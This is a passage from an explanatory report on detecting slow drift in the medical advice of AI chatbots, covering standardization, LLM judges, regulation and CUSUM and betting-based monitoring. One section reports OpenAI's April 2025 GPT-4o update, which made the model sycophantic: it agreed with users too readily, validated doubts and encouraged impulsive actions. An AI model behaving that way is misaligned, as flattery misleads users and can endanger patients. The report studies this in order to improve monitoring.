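Suppose that a chatbot advises emergency care in 50% of conversations about one topic, such as chest pain, and in 12.5% of all others. If chest pain's share of the traffic falls from 20% in January to 16% in June, the overall rate falls from 20% to $0.16 \times 50\% + 0.84 \times 12.5\% = 18.5\%$, although the advice on each topic is unchanged. To remove this effect, the tester standardizes the rate, which means applying the same fixed weights on every date:

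$$A_t^{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k^{*}\, p_{k,t}.$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the advice rate for topic $k$ on date $t$, and $w_k^{*}$ is that topic's share in a chosen reference period. With January's shares as weights, June's standardized rate is $0.20 \times 50\% + 0.80 \times 12.5\% = 20\%$, the same as in January.

Standardizing can also reveal a change that the overall rate hides:

| | Share of chest-pain questions | Emergency advice, chest pain | Emergency advice, other topics | Overall rate | Standardized rate |
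|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |
| June, only the case mix changes | 16% | 50% | 12.5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| June, the case mix and the advice change | 24% | 43.75% | 12.5% | 20% | 18.75% |

In the last row, chest-pain patients get emergency advice less often, but more of them are asking, so the overall rate stays at 20%.

The method only removes differences that the tester has measured. If chest-pain patients are older in June than in January, their advice rate may rise for good reason, and weighting by topic alone won't correct for the age difference. The tester can use finer categories, such as topic by age group, but some will then contain very few conversations. If only ten of 1,000 June conversations concerned chest pain, the standardized rate would have a standard error of more than three points.

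The categories usually come from a language model. In a check of 100 conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier assigned the same question type as a human reader 82% of the time. Most of its errors were between similar types, such as labelling a question about someone's own illness as general information. If a new version of the classifier labelled such questions differently, the case mix would appear to change when it hadn't. The tester should therefore use one version to classify conversations from all dates.

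### Grading thousands of answers

Clinicians can't read every reply a hospital's AI gives, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 such studies. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates the review compared, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher for narrow factual checks than for open-ended work such as counselling.

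Raw agreement can be flattering. If 3% of replies miss an emergency, a judge that approves every reply will agree with clinicians 97% of the time and find none of the misses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The approving judge scores 0. In ten studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The study with a kappa of 0.59 had 80% raw agreement, which implies that about 51% agreement would be expected by chance.

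The choice of experts also matters. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that judges can score fluent writing above correct content, and that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may miss the same errors. The bias toward fluent writing is a particular worry when monitoring drift, because an update that improved only the style could look like an improvement in the advice.

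A judge with constant errors can still be useful for tracking change. Suppose Judge A correctly marks 95% of the replies that advise emergency care and wrongly marks 2% of the others. Judge B, a newer version, marks 90% and 1%:

| | True rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January replies | 20% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| June replies, advice unchanged | 20% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| June replies, advice changed | 18.5% | 19.2% | 17.5% |

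If the hospital used either judge throughout, it would measure the real fall of 1.5 points as slightly smaller. But if it graded January's replies with Judge A and June's with Judge B, it would find a fall of 1.8 points even if there had been no real fall. Kaplan's finding that the judge added little noise doesn't apply here, because that test used the same judge throughout. Changing judges adds a bias that more questions can't average out.

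This can easily happen without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, and hosted models can change or disappear. The remedy is to re-grade a stored set of old answers:

1. Keep a random set of complete answers from each period, with the questions and the original grades.
2. Grade the same set again on a schedule, and whenever the judge or its instructions change.
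3. Compare the new grades with the old ones. The answers are identical, so any difference comes from the judge.
4. If the judge has shifted, grade the earlier periods again with the new version before drawing a trend.

In the example, Judge B would give January's stored replies 18.8%, the same as June's, and the false drift would disappear. Grading the set twice on one day would also measure how much the judge's grades vary by chance. An open-weights judge run on the hospital's own computers avoids unannounced changes but may be less accurate than the best hosted models.

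### Correcting the judge with a small clinician-graded sample

Re-grading can't show whether the judge is right, or whether it handles a new model's style as well as the old one's. For that, clinicians have to grade some of the answers. They don't need to grade many, because the hospital can use their grades to correct the machine's instead of replacing them:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on all replies} + (\text{clinicians' rate} - \text{judge's rate on the sample}).$$

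Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose Judge B grades 20,000 replies and finds emergency advice in 18.8%. Clinicians then grade a random 400 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find emergency advice in 79 (19.75%). The judge had marked 74 of the 400 (18.5%), because it missed eight and wrongly marked three. Adding the 1.25-point difference to 18.8% gives a corrected rate of 20.05%.

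The 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 points for the 400 clinician grades alone. Without the judge, clinicians would have to grade about 2,100 replies to get the same precision. The margin is smaller because the judge and the clinicians agree on most replies, which leaves only their disagreements to estimate. With a poor judge, the method would still be unbiased but would save little work.

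Even so, two such samples couldn't reliably detect the fall from 20% to 18.5%, because the margin of error on the difference between the dates would be about 2.4 points. The hospital would need about 4,000 clinician grades per date to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It can reduce that number by keeping the same judge throughout and using clinicians mainly to check that the judge's errors haven't changed.

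If the clinicians grading the replies become stricter between January and June, June's replies will look worse even if their quality hasn't changed. Having the clinicians grade a mix of replies from both months, with the dates hidden, prevents this.

### Missing patient groups and privacy

A random sample of 400 replies would contain only about 20 from a group that makes up 5% of patients. If the judge makes more mistakes with that group's dialect or language, the overall correction won't fix the group's figures. Clinicians therefore need to grade extra replies from small groups, and the hospital has to give those replies less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

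Records often don't include the group a patient belongs to. A hospital can use MedLog's target field to look up a patient's age and sex, but the smallest version of MedLog, which Noori and colleagues designed for places with few resources, requires only the header, model and outputs. With only those fields, a hospital could detect that advice had changed but not which patients were affected.

Chatbot companies may know something about the account holder, who isn't always the patient. Only 46% to 64% of the donated health conversations concerned the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. A breakdown by the account holder's age would therefore count some questions about babies as questions about adults. Using only conversations that mention the patient's age avoids that error, but people who mention it may differ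 from those who don't.

A judge without the patient's health details can also miss differences between groups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella graded 5,657 conversations a second time, giving the judge the health details each user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. Conversations of users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those of users aged 18 to 25. The researchers attribute this to older users having disclosed more illnesses and medicines, not to ChatGPT treating them differently.

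But these details are also sensitive. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) classified 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of them. It found direct clinical identifiers, such as a patient number, in 632 conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program to remove names and email addresses on each donor's computer before the upload. Removing ages, places and illnesses as well would have protected people better but made it impossible to compare groups.

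MedLog reduces the exposure of patient data by allowing records to point to data in the hospital's own systems instead of copying it. Hospitals could also compare trends by sharing only monthly counts of replies and recommendations for each topic and patient group, which are enough to standardize to a fixed case mix. But very small counts can identify a patient, so hospitals often have to withhold them, and those counts belong to the groups that an overall average is most likely to hide. Combining several months would make the counts safer to share, but hospitals would find any drift later.

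## Incident reports and duties after launch

Hospitals and AI companies rarely publish their logs, so outsiders often learn about a faulty change only if the company chooses to describe it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of changes that made their models worse. These changes had passed the companies' own tests, and users' complaints helped expose them.

### Faults that passed the tests

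On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version agreed with users too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses on several measures, and this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main measure that had been limiting sycophancy.

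Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

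Anthropic's faults took longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes errors in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
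- From 25 August, some servers occasionally gave a high probability to word pieces that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- In late August, new code exposed a compiler error that sometimes removed the most probable word piece from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

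Noise makes a fault this rare hard to detect. Suppose a health chatbot normally advises emergency care for 90% of chest-pain patients, and a routing fault removes this advice from every reply it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of replies, the overall rate falls only to 89.3%. A tester would need about 28,000 answers from before the fault began and 28,000 from after for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the fault affected 16% of replies, the rate would fall to 75.6%, and about 100 answers from each period would be enough, but only if the tester happened to collect the second set during the worst hour.

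Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later series of faults, from March and April 2026, in its coding and office products. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found the limit's effect only by removing lines of the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

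These three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The case shows how a few sudden changes can resemble gradual drift.

| Incident | Checks before release | Time until the fix | Changes to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Automated tests, expert testers, trial with some users | About 5 days | Tests for sycophancy; behaviour problems can now block a release |
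| Claude servers, August–September 2025 | Benchmarks, safety tests, release to a small group first | From 8 days to at least 6 weeks | More sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Code review, internal use, automated tests | From 4 days to 5 weeks | Broad tests of each model after every change to its instructions; more gradual releases |

### What the incidents imply for medical advice

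None of the three accounts compares medical advice before and after the fault. Anthropic's two accounts don't discuss health. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health and acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier. Its usual safety tests already included questions about health and suicide, so such tests don't necessarily catch a change in how readily a model agrees.

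Any effects on medical advice are therefore inferences, some stronger than others. There is good evidence that the amount of reasoning matters. In Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment, raising one model's reasoning effort more than halved its high-dose opioid recommendations. A sycophantic model would plausibly agree more often with a patient who wanted to stop taking a medicine. A word limit could remove the sentence about when to seek urgent help, but the only harm Anthropic measured was to coding.

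The health-specific incidents reported in 2026 concern individual patients. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a lawsuit from July that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Even if the allegations are true, these two cases can't show whether ChatGPT had become more likely to give such advice, because that depends on what it told thousands of similar patients.

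### Why nobody reports a three-point shift

Suppose a million people with chest pain consult a chatbot in January and another million in June. If the share told to seek emergency care falls from 90% to 87%, the number not told to rises from 100,000 to 130,000. None of these people can know whether they would have got different advice in January, so they can't report the drift.

The company might notice the drift by counting complaints. If one in a thousand of the people who didn't get emergency advice later complained, complaints would rise from 100 to 130. But the number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week grew by about 30% between January and July 2026, so complaints could have risen by the same proportion without any drift. To distinguish drift from growth in use, the company would have to divide the complaints by the number of comparable consultations, a figure that outsiders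 don't have.

Complaints also depend on how visible the fault is. Anyone can see that Thai characters don't belong in an English answer, but a reply that leaves out a recommendation looks ordinary. A drift towards too much caution may be even harder to notice. A patient who makes an unnecessary trip to the emergency department will usually go home relieved, and may think the chatbot was right to be careful.

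Companies also decide which incidents to describe, so readers can't use published incidents to estimate how often faults occur. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle, though it has since promised to announce subtle updates too. Anthropic notes that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, the providers gave no details.

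### What regulators require of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but reporting still relies on someone connecting a harm to the product.

Planned monitoring could find changes that nobody reports, but it seems to be uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure counts plans, so it doesn't show how many tools are monitored in practice, or how well. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices and that regulators have had no central way to track their performance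 in use. The FDA has now commissioned a system to do this.

The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a device maker describes the updates it plans to make, how it will test them, and how it will reverse an update that makes the device worse. These plans work less well if the device relies on another company's language model, because that company may change the model in ways the device maker did not plan for or even know about.

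The FDA has not yet settled its approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a change in policy. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

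Some ideas in the paper would help to detect drift. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples of output, and monitoring for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz finds that it has been reluctant to do so in the past. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers a new check of the device, but a generative system can drift without a design change. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to require some of the monitoring. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath the device, as well as the maker's own software.

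The European Union's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to requiring a drift test. Makers must collect data on their devices after launch and report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. But a small shift in advice may never produce a recognisable incident, so reporting based on incidents could miss it.

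The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which are likely to include AI medical devices, according to Rotalinti and colleagues. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with many requirements due to start in stages up to August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2028.

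Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for device makers in June 2025. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that regulators usually rely on makers to monitor devices continuously, and use audits and reporting duties to check that they do. Neither the UK nor the US has finished adapting its rules to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes officials from both countries discussing their continuing work at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

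The most specific international text on drift is *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft dated 7 April from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. It is neither regulation nor guidance, so makers don't have to follow it. It lists changes in third-party, general-purpose models among the risks to a device's performance. It also notes that a generative model's answers can vary without the model getting better or worse, and suggests that makers develop measures to separate expected variation from drift, which is the purpose of an instability floor.

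The draft also suggests recording prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, and checking how often clinicians override a device's output. A rise in overrides could reveal a problem even if the model seems to be working normally. Makers often depend on hospitals to collect these data, but they are still legally responsible for monitoring.

### Chatbots outside the device rules

Whether software counts as a medical device in the US, the EU or the UK depends largely on what its maker offers it for. A chatbot sold to triage chest pain is probably a device. A company that offers a general assistant, or presents its health feature as a source of information, can argue that its product isn't one, even if patients describe the same symptoms and get the same answers. US law also exempts some software for clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

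This leaves the most widely used systems with the fewest duties. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. An update could therefore change the emergency advice a general chatbot gives to thousands of people without triggering a device maker's duty to investigate. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to keep tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device outside the device rules.

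Other laws can still apply. The UK's data protection regulator published guidance in 2023 that covers any AI that processes personal data. Rotalinti and colleagues cite the regulator's warning that unmonitored drift can have unjustified adverse effects on people. This guidance could apply to a consumer chatbot that isn't a medical device, though it concerns the fair and accurate use of personal data rather than the quality of medical care.

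### When drift becomes a significant change

Anyone with a duty to act on drift needs a way to decide how much drift matters. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend considering its speed, size, cause and impact, and setting thresholds in advance for a warning and for action. They suggest several measures of size, including the proportion of patients whose care would change. By that measure, a fall of three percentage points in how often chest-pain patients are told to seek emergency care affects at least three in every hundred of them.

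The thresholds should depend on what the system does. More false alarms might be acceptable in a screening tool if they mainly create extra work, but a triage tool needs a stricter limit because even a small increase in missed illness can be dangerous. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a sudden, large drift in triage could justify suspending the system, while a slow, small drift in a decision-support tool might require only closer monitoring and a planned correction.

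This is sensible, but as with the hourly tests of model endpoints, slow drift could go undetected if the maker compares each version only with the one before. With a three-point threshold, four successive updates could each lower the rate of emergency advice by two points, from 90% to 82%, without triggering action. To catch this, a rule would have to set a fixed starting point as well as a maximum change.

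### The case for stricter duties and the cost

Dolin and colleagues argue that current monitoring is too manual and sporadic, and that patients may suffer significant harm before clinicians notice a decline in performance. They propose formal statistical tests with stated error rates, first for changes in the data and then for a loss of performance. If performance has fallen, further analysis would identify the affected patients. Their paper covers predictive models and deliberately excludes language models, but its argument about late detection applies at least as well to chatbots, whose makers can replace them several times a year.

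The details of such a test would matter as much as the duty to run it. Dolin and colleagues start from the assumption that performance has not fallen by more than an acceptable amount, $\tau$, and raise an alarm only if the data contradict it:

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau, \qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau.$$

Here $M_{t_0}$ and $M_{t_1}$ are the system's performance before and after deployment. If a regulator used this as a pass mark, a maker could pass by collecting very little data, because 50 answers would rarely be enough to prove a change. The regulator could instead require the maker to show that any fall was smaller than $\tau$, which would be harder with fewer answers. With a steady advice rate of 90% and a tolerance $\tau$ of three points, a maker would need about 1,240 independent answers per date for an 80% chance of passing at the usual one-sided 5% level.

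The main objection to such duties is that they could do patients more harm than good. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly designed framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, also wants regulation to support innovation and calls for oversight based on risk. Both positions are compatible with monitoring, but they are reasons not to impose the same programme on every product.

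These checks would burden small companies more than large ones. At the prices Young and Matthews paid, 2,480 answers would cost about a dollar, but clinicians would have to write and check the cases. They would also need time to review samples of real conversations. If a clinician needed two minutes per reply, 400 replies would take about 13 hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this every week, while a start-up with a few thousand might struggle to do it every month. Drift in the start-up's product would also affect far fewer people, which is a good reason to scale the duty to a product's reach as well as its risk.

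Requiring a small clinic to detect drift in its own records would be nearly pointless. With 20 chest-pain conversations a month, the clinic would need more than seven years to collect the 1,770 answers required for one side of a comparison between 90% and 87%. It makes more sense for the maker to run the tests, or for many clinics to pool their records. The developer of a foundation model could also test it once for all the companies that build on it, but each company would still have to test its own instructions and medical sources.

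## Monitoring designs that could detect slow drift

A test for slow drift has to be repeated for months, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. The design therefore has to add up weak evidence from many weeks while keeping false alarms rare. Hospitals and vaccine researchers have used statistical charts to do this for about twenty years, and similar charts could track an AI system's advice.

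### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot the same set of chest-pain cases every week and compares each week's answers with January's at the usual 5% significance level. If the chatbot never changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

Pooling all the answers collected so far makes false alarms less likely, because successive tests then share most of their data, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with each test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that researchers who keep testing at the 5% level will find a difference between two identical treatments. It is 14% with five tests, 25% with 20, 32% with 50 and 53% with 1,000. It eventually reaches 100%, so testing indefinitely in this way will eventually show drift in a model that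 hasn't changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the same effect on language models that grade other models' answers. One common monitoring method repeats a significance test on the most recent scores whenever a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Medical researchers often avoid this by fixing the total risk of a false alarm in advance and dividing it among the planned tests. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes how vaccine safety monitors allocate this risk in proportion to the data that have arrived. This method suits a study with an end date, but a chatbot may stay in use for years, so controlling how often false alarms occur is more practical than limiting the chance of ever having one.

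### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does this by keeping a running total of the evidence for a change. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend it for monitoring surgeons. After each patient, or each answer, the total becomes

$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the score for that answer. The chart starts at zero, never goes below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$.

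Suppose every story in the chest-pain panel is a true emergency, so any reply without emergency advice is a missed referral. The miss rate is 10% in January, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 13%, which would lower the rate of correct answers from 90% to 87%. The best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the new miss rate to its probability at the old one. Each missed referral adds $\ln(0.13/0.10) = 0.262$ to the running total, and each correct answer adds $\ln(0.87/0.90) = -0.034$.

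One miss therefore raises the chart about as much as eight correct answers lower it. The average score per answer is $\mu_0 = -0.00428$ at the old rate and $\mu_1 = 0.00461$ at the new one. With a threshold of 5, the standard approximations for the average number of answers are

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{\mu_1} \approx 870, \qquad \text{time between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{|\mu_0|} \approx 33{,}000.$$

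At 200 answers a week, the chart would detect the fall after about four weeks on average and raise a false alarm about once every three years. The formulas behind these estimates ignore that the last miss usually carries the chart a little past the threshold. Allowing for that gives about 890 answers before detection and 37,000 between false alarms, so the approximations are close enough for planning. Both intervals vary widely, and some detection delays would be twice the average.

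A gradual fall takes much longer to detect. The chart tends to rise only when more than 11.4% of answers are misses, and in a slow decline the miss rate stays below that level for a long time. If the advice rate fell steadily from 90% to 87% over 26 weeks, the average delay would be about 16 or 17 weeks, based on a numerical approximation that accounts for the changing rate. By then the advice rate would have fallen by almost two points.

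The false-alarm figure also depends on knowing the January rate accurately. If the true miss rate was 11% and the tester had measured it as 10%, an unchanged chatbot would trigger a false alarm about every 5,300 answers, or every six months instead of every three years. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 answers, so the tester should collect several months' worth of answers in January, before the chart starts.

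Stories also have different miss rates. Steiner and Woodall use scores that allow for each patient's expected risk $p_t$:

$$m_t = \ln\frac{R}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t}\ \text{ for a miss}, \qquad m_t = \ln\frac{1}{1 - p_t + R\,p_t}\ \text{ for a correct answer}.$$

Here $R$ is the factor increase in the odds of a miss that the tester wants to detect. In the example $R$ is 1.34, and the scores above are for a story with a 10% miss rate. A miss on a vague story that the chatbot already missed 30% of the time adds only 0.198 because it is less surprising.

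Before relying on the chart, a tester should also simulate it by drawing random answers from those stored in January and adding artificial drift. Rules tuned on one model can fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested CUSUM rules for detecting drift within long conversations. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to other models detected drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

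### Tests that stay valid whenever the tester stops

Another group of methods treats monitoring as a betting game. The tester starts with $1 and, before each answer, bets that misses have become more common. The odds are fair if the miss rate is still 10%, so no betting strategy makes money on average if the chatbot hasn't changed. If the tester's money grows to many times the original $1, the chatbot has probably changed.

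In the chest-pain example, a miss would multiply the tester's money by 1.3 and a correct answer would multiply it by 0.967. At a 10% miss rate the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 1.3 + 0.9 \times 0.967 = 1$. The tester's wealth $W_t$ is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the risk of a false alarm at any time:

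$$P(W_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

If the alarm is set at $20, an unchanged chatbot has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm, however often the tester checks the results.

The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores, but unlike the CUSUM, the bettor's wealth has no floor. After a year without drift, or 10,400 answers, the logarithm of the wealth would typically be about −44. If the advice rate then fell to 87%, the bettor would need almost another year to recover and reach $20. Steiner and Woodall describe the same problem in a popular chart that adds up expected minus actual deaths. A surgeon with a long run of good results builds up credit, which delays the alarm when results get worse.

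*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation and combining the results. In one version, the tester adds up the wealth from all the bets and raises an alarm when the total reaches $33,000. This guarantees an average of at least 33,000 answers between false alarms, even if the miss rate varies from answer to answer, as long as it never exceeds 10%.

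Li's comparison suggests that betting methods can also be more sensitive. When a slightly more lenient version replaced a grading model, a betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A carefully tuned method related to the CUSUM chart detected it in only 8% and 40%. Li's test adjusts the size of its bets to the data, whereas a CUSUM chart works best for the size of change that the tester chose in advance. The chart is still easier to explain to a hospital committee, and a tester could run both on the same answers.

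### What surgical and vaccine monitoring found

Two British public inquiries drew attention to these charts. One examined deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the other examined Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many patients. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a method similar to CUSUM to the records from both cases. The method could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the publication of a 1991 national register of heart surgery. For Shipman, it could have raised one in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the deaths used for comparison.

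A pilot study for the Shipman Inquiry also showed how case mix can cause false alarms. According to the news report *Shipman repeat*, 33 family doctors crossed the alarm threshold. The researchers thought most of the additional alarms came from poor data and from doctors with many patients in nursing homes or hospices.

Since 2007, England has run a national system of CUSUM charts that checks hospital deaths every month for 122 diagnoses and procedures. The system grew out of work for the Bristol inquiry. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many alerts chance alone would cause. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, and 135 hospital organisations have about 16,500 charts between them, which gives about 17 false alarms a year. Over three years, false alarms could account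 for 49 of the 255 alerts.

In the year before an alert, the risk of death rose by about 5% a month. In the nine months after it, the risk fell by 61%. The warning letters may not have caused this fall, because it began before most hospitals could have received them. A chart is most likely to trigger an alert after a run of bad luck, and results usually improve after that even if nobody acts.

Hospitals' investigations give better evidence that the alerts were useful. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 154 alerts that the regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. Hospitals found care that they could improve in 69% of these cases and errors in the coding of diagnoses in 50%. In 25%, they thought failings in care could have affected patients' outcomes. But the study didn't review hospitals without alerts, where a careful reading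 of patients' notes might also find care to improve. The system was also slow, with a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital.

Vaccine monitoring has to compare recently vaccinated people with a suitable baseline. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes a US system that checked the records of 9.2 million people every week. Over three years it raised ten alarms about five vaccines. One led to a change in national vaccination policy. The other nine were false, for reasons including inaccurate baseline rates and changes in how clinics recorded illnesses.

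A change in record-keeping can reverse the result. When researchers first tested the US system, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a long-term trend in recorded seizures, most likely caused by better data collection at clinics. A new grading model could similarly create a false trend in an AI monitor.

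One remedy is to test the monitor on comparisons where there should be no effect. OHDSI's *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data* reports a study that used 93 pairs of a vaccine and an outcome that researchers believed to be unrelated. Comparisons with historical rates tended to show increases in risk for these pairs, sometimes as large as 100%. Adjusting for age and sex reduced false positives, and using the unrelated pairs to correct the results reduced them further, but this correction also made the monitor miss more real effects.

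AI testers have a large advantage over surgeons, who can't operate on extra patients just to get more data. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons whose patients' death rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, close to the 10% to 13% rise in the chest-pain example. After a hundred more patients, only 15% of the charts designed for a change of that size were above the alarm threshold. A tester can collect a hundred more answers from a chatbot in minutes.

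### A framework from predictive medical AI

Dolin and colleagues propose a framework that tests first for changes in the data and then for a loss of performance. It separates three kinds of change. The patient population may have changed, for example by getting older. An illness may have become more common, as flu does in winter. Or the same symptoms may now call for a different answer, perhaps because of a new guideline.

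Besides the comparison with performance at launch, the framework includes two tests that would be useful for a chatbot. One compares performance with a fixed minimum, which can detect a series of small declines that might each seem acceptable. The other analyzes patients' characteristics and the system's errors together, which can detect errors moving from one group to another even if the overall error rate stays the same.

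The monitor then looks for the largest decline among patient groups above a minimum size. Without that minimum, the search would find a handful of patients whose results were poor by chance.

The framework excludes generative models such as chatbots. Dolin and colleagues list random variation in answers, changing prompts and feedback loops among the problems it doesn't yet cover. Its basic tests compare two periods, so a tester who repeated them every week would need a sequential correction. Dolin and colleagues call detecting gradual decline within patient groups an open problem, particularly when correct answers are scarce. A question panel makes detection easier because clinicians decide the correct answers in advance, but only for the stories it contains.

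### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Many monitors compare recent results with a moving average of earlier ones. This works for sudden changes, but slow drift shifts the moving average too. Suppose the rate of emergency advice falls steadily by three points a year and the baseline is the average of the previous 26 weeks. That average lags about 13 weeks behind the present, so the current rate would never be more than about 0.8 points below it. The CUSUM chart in the example tends to rise only when the rate is more than 1.4 points below its baseline, so the fall could continue for years without a reliable alarm. With a fixed January baseline, the gap would reach three points by the end of the year.

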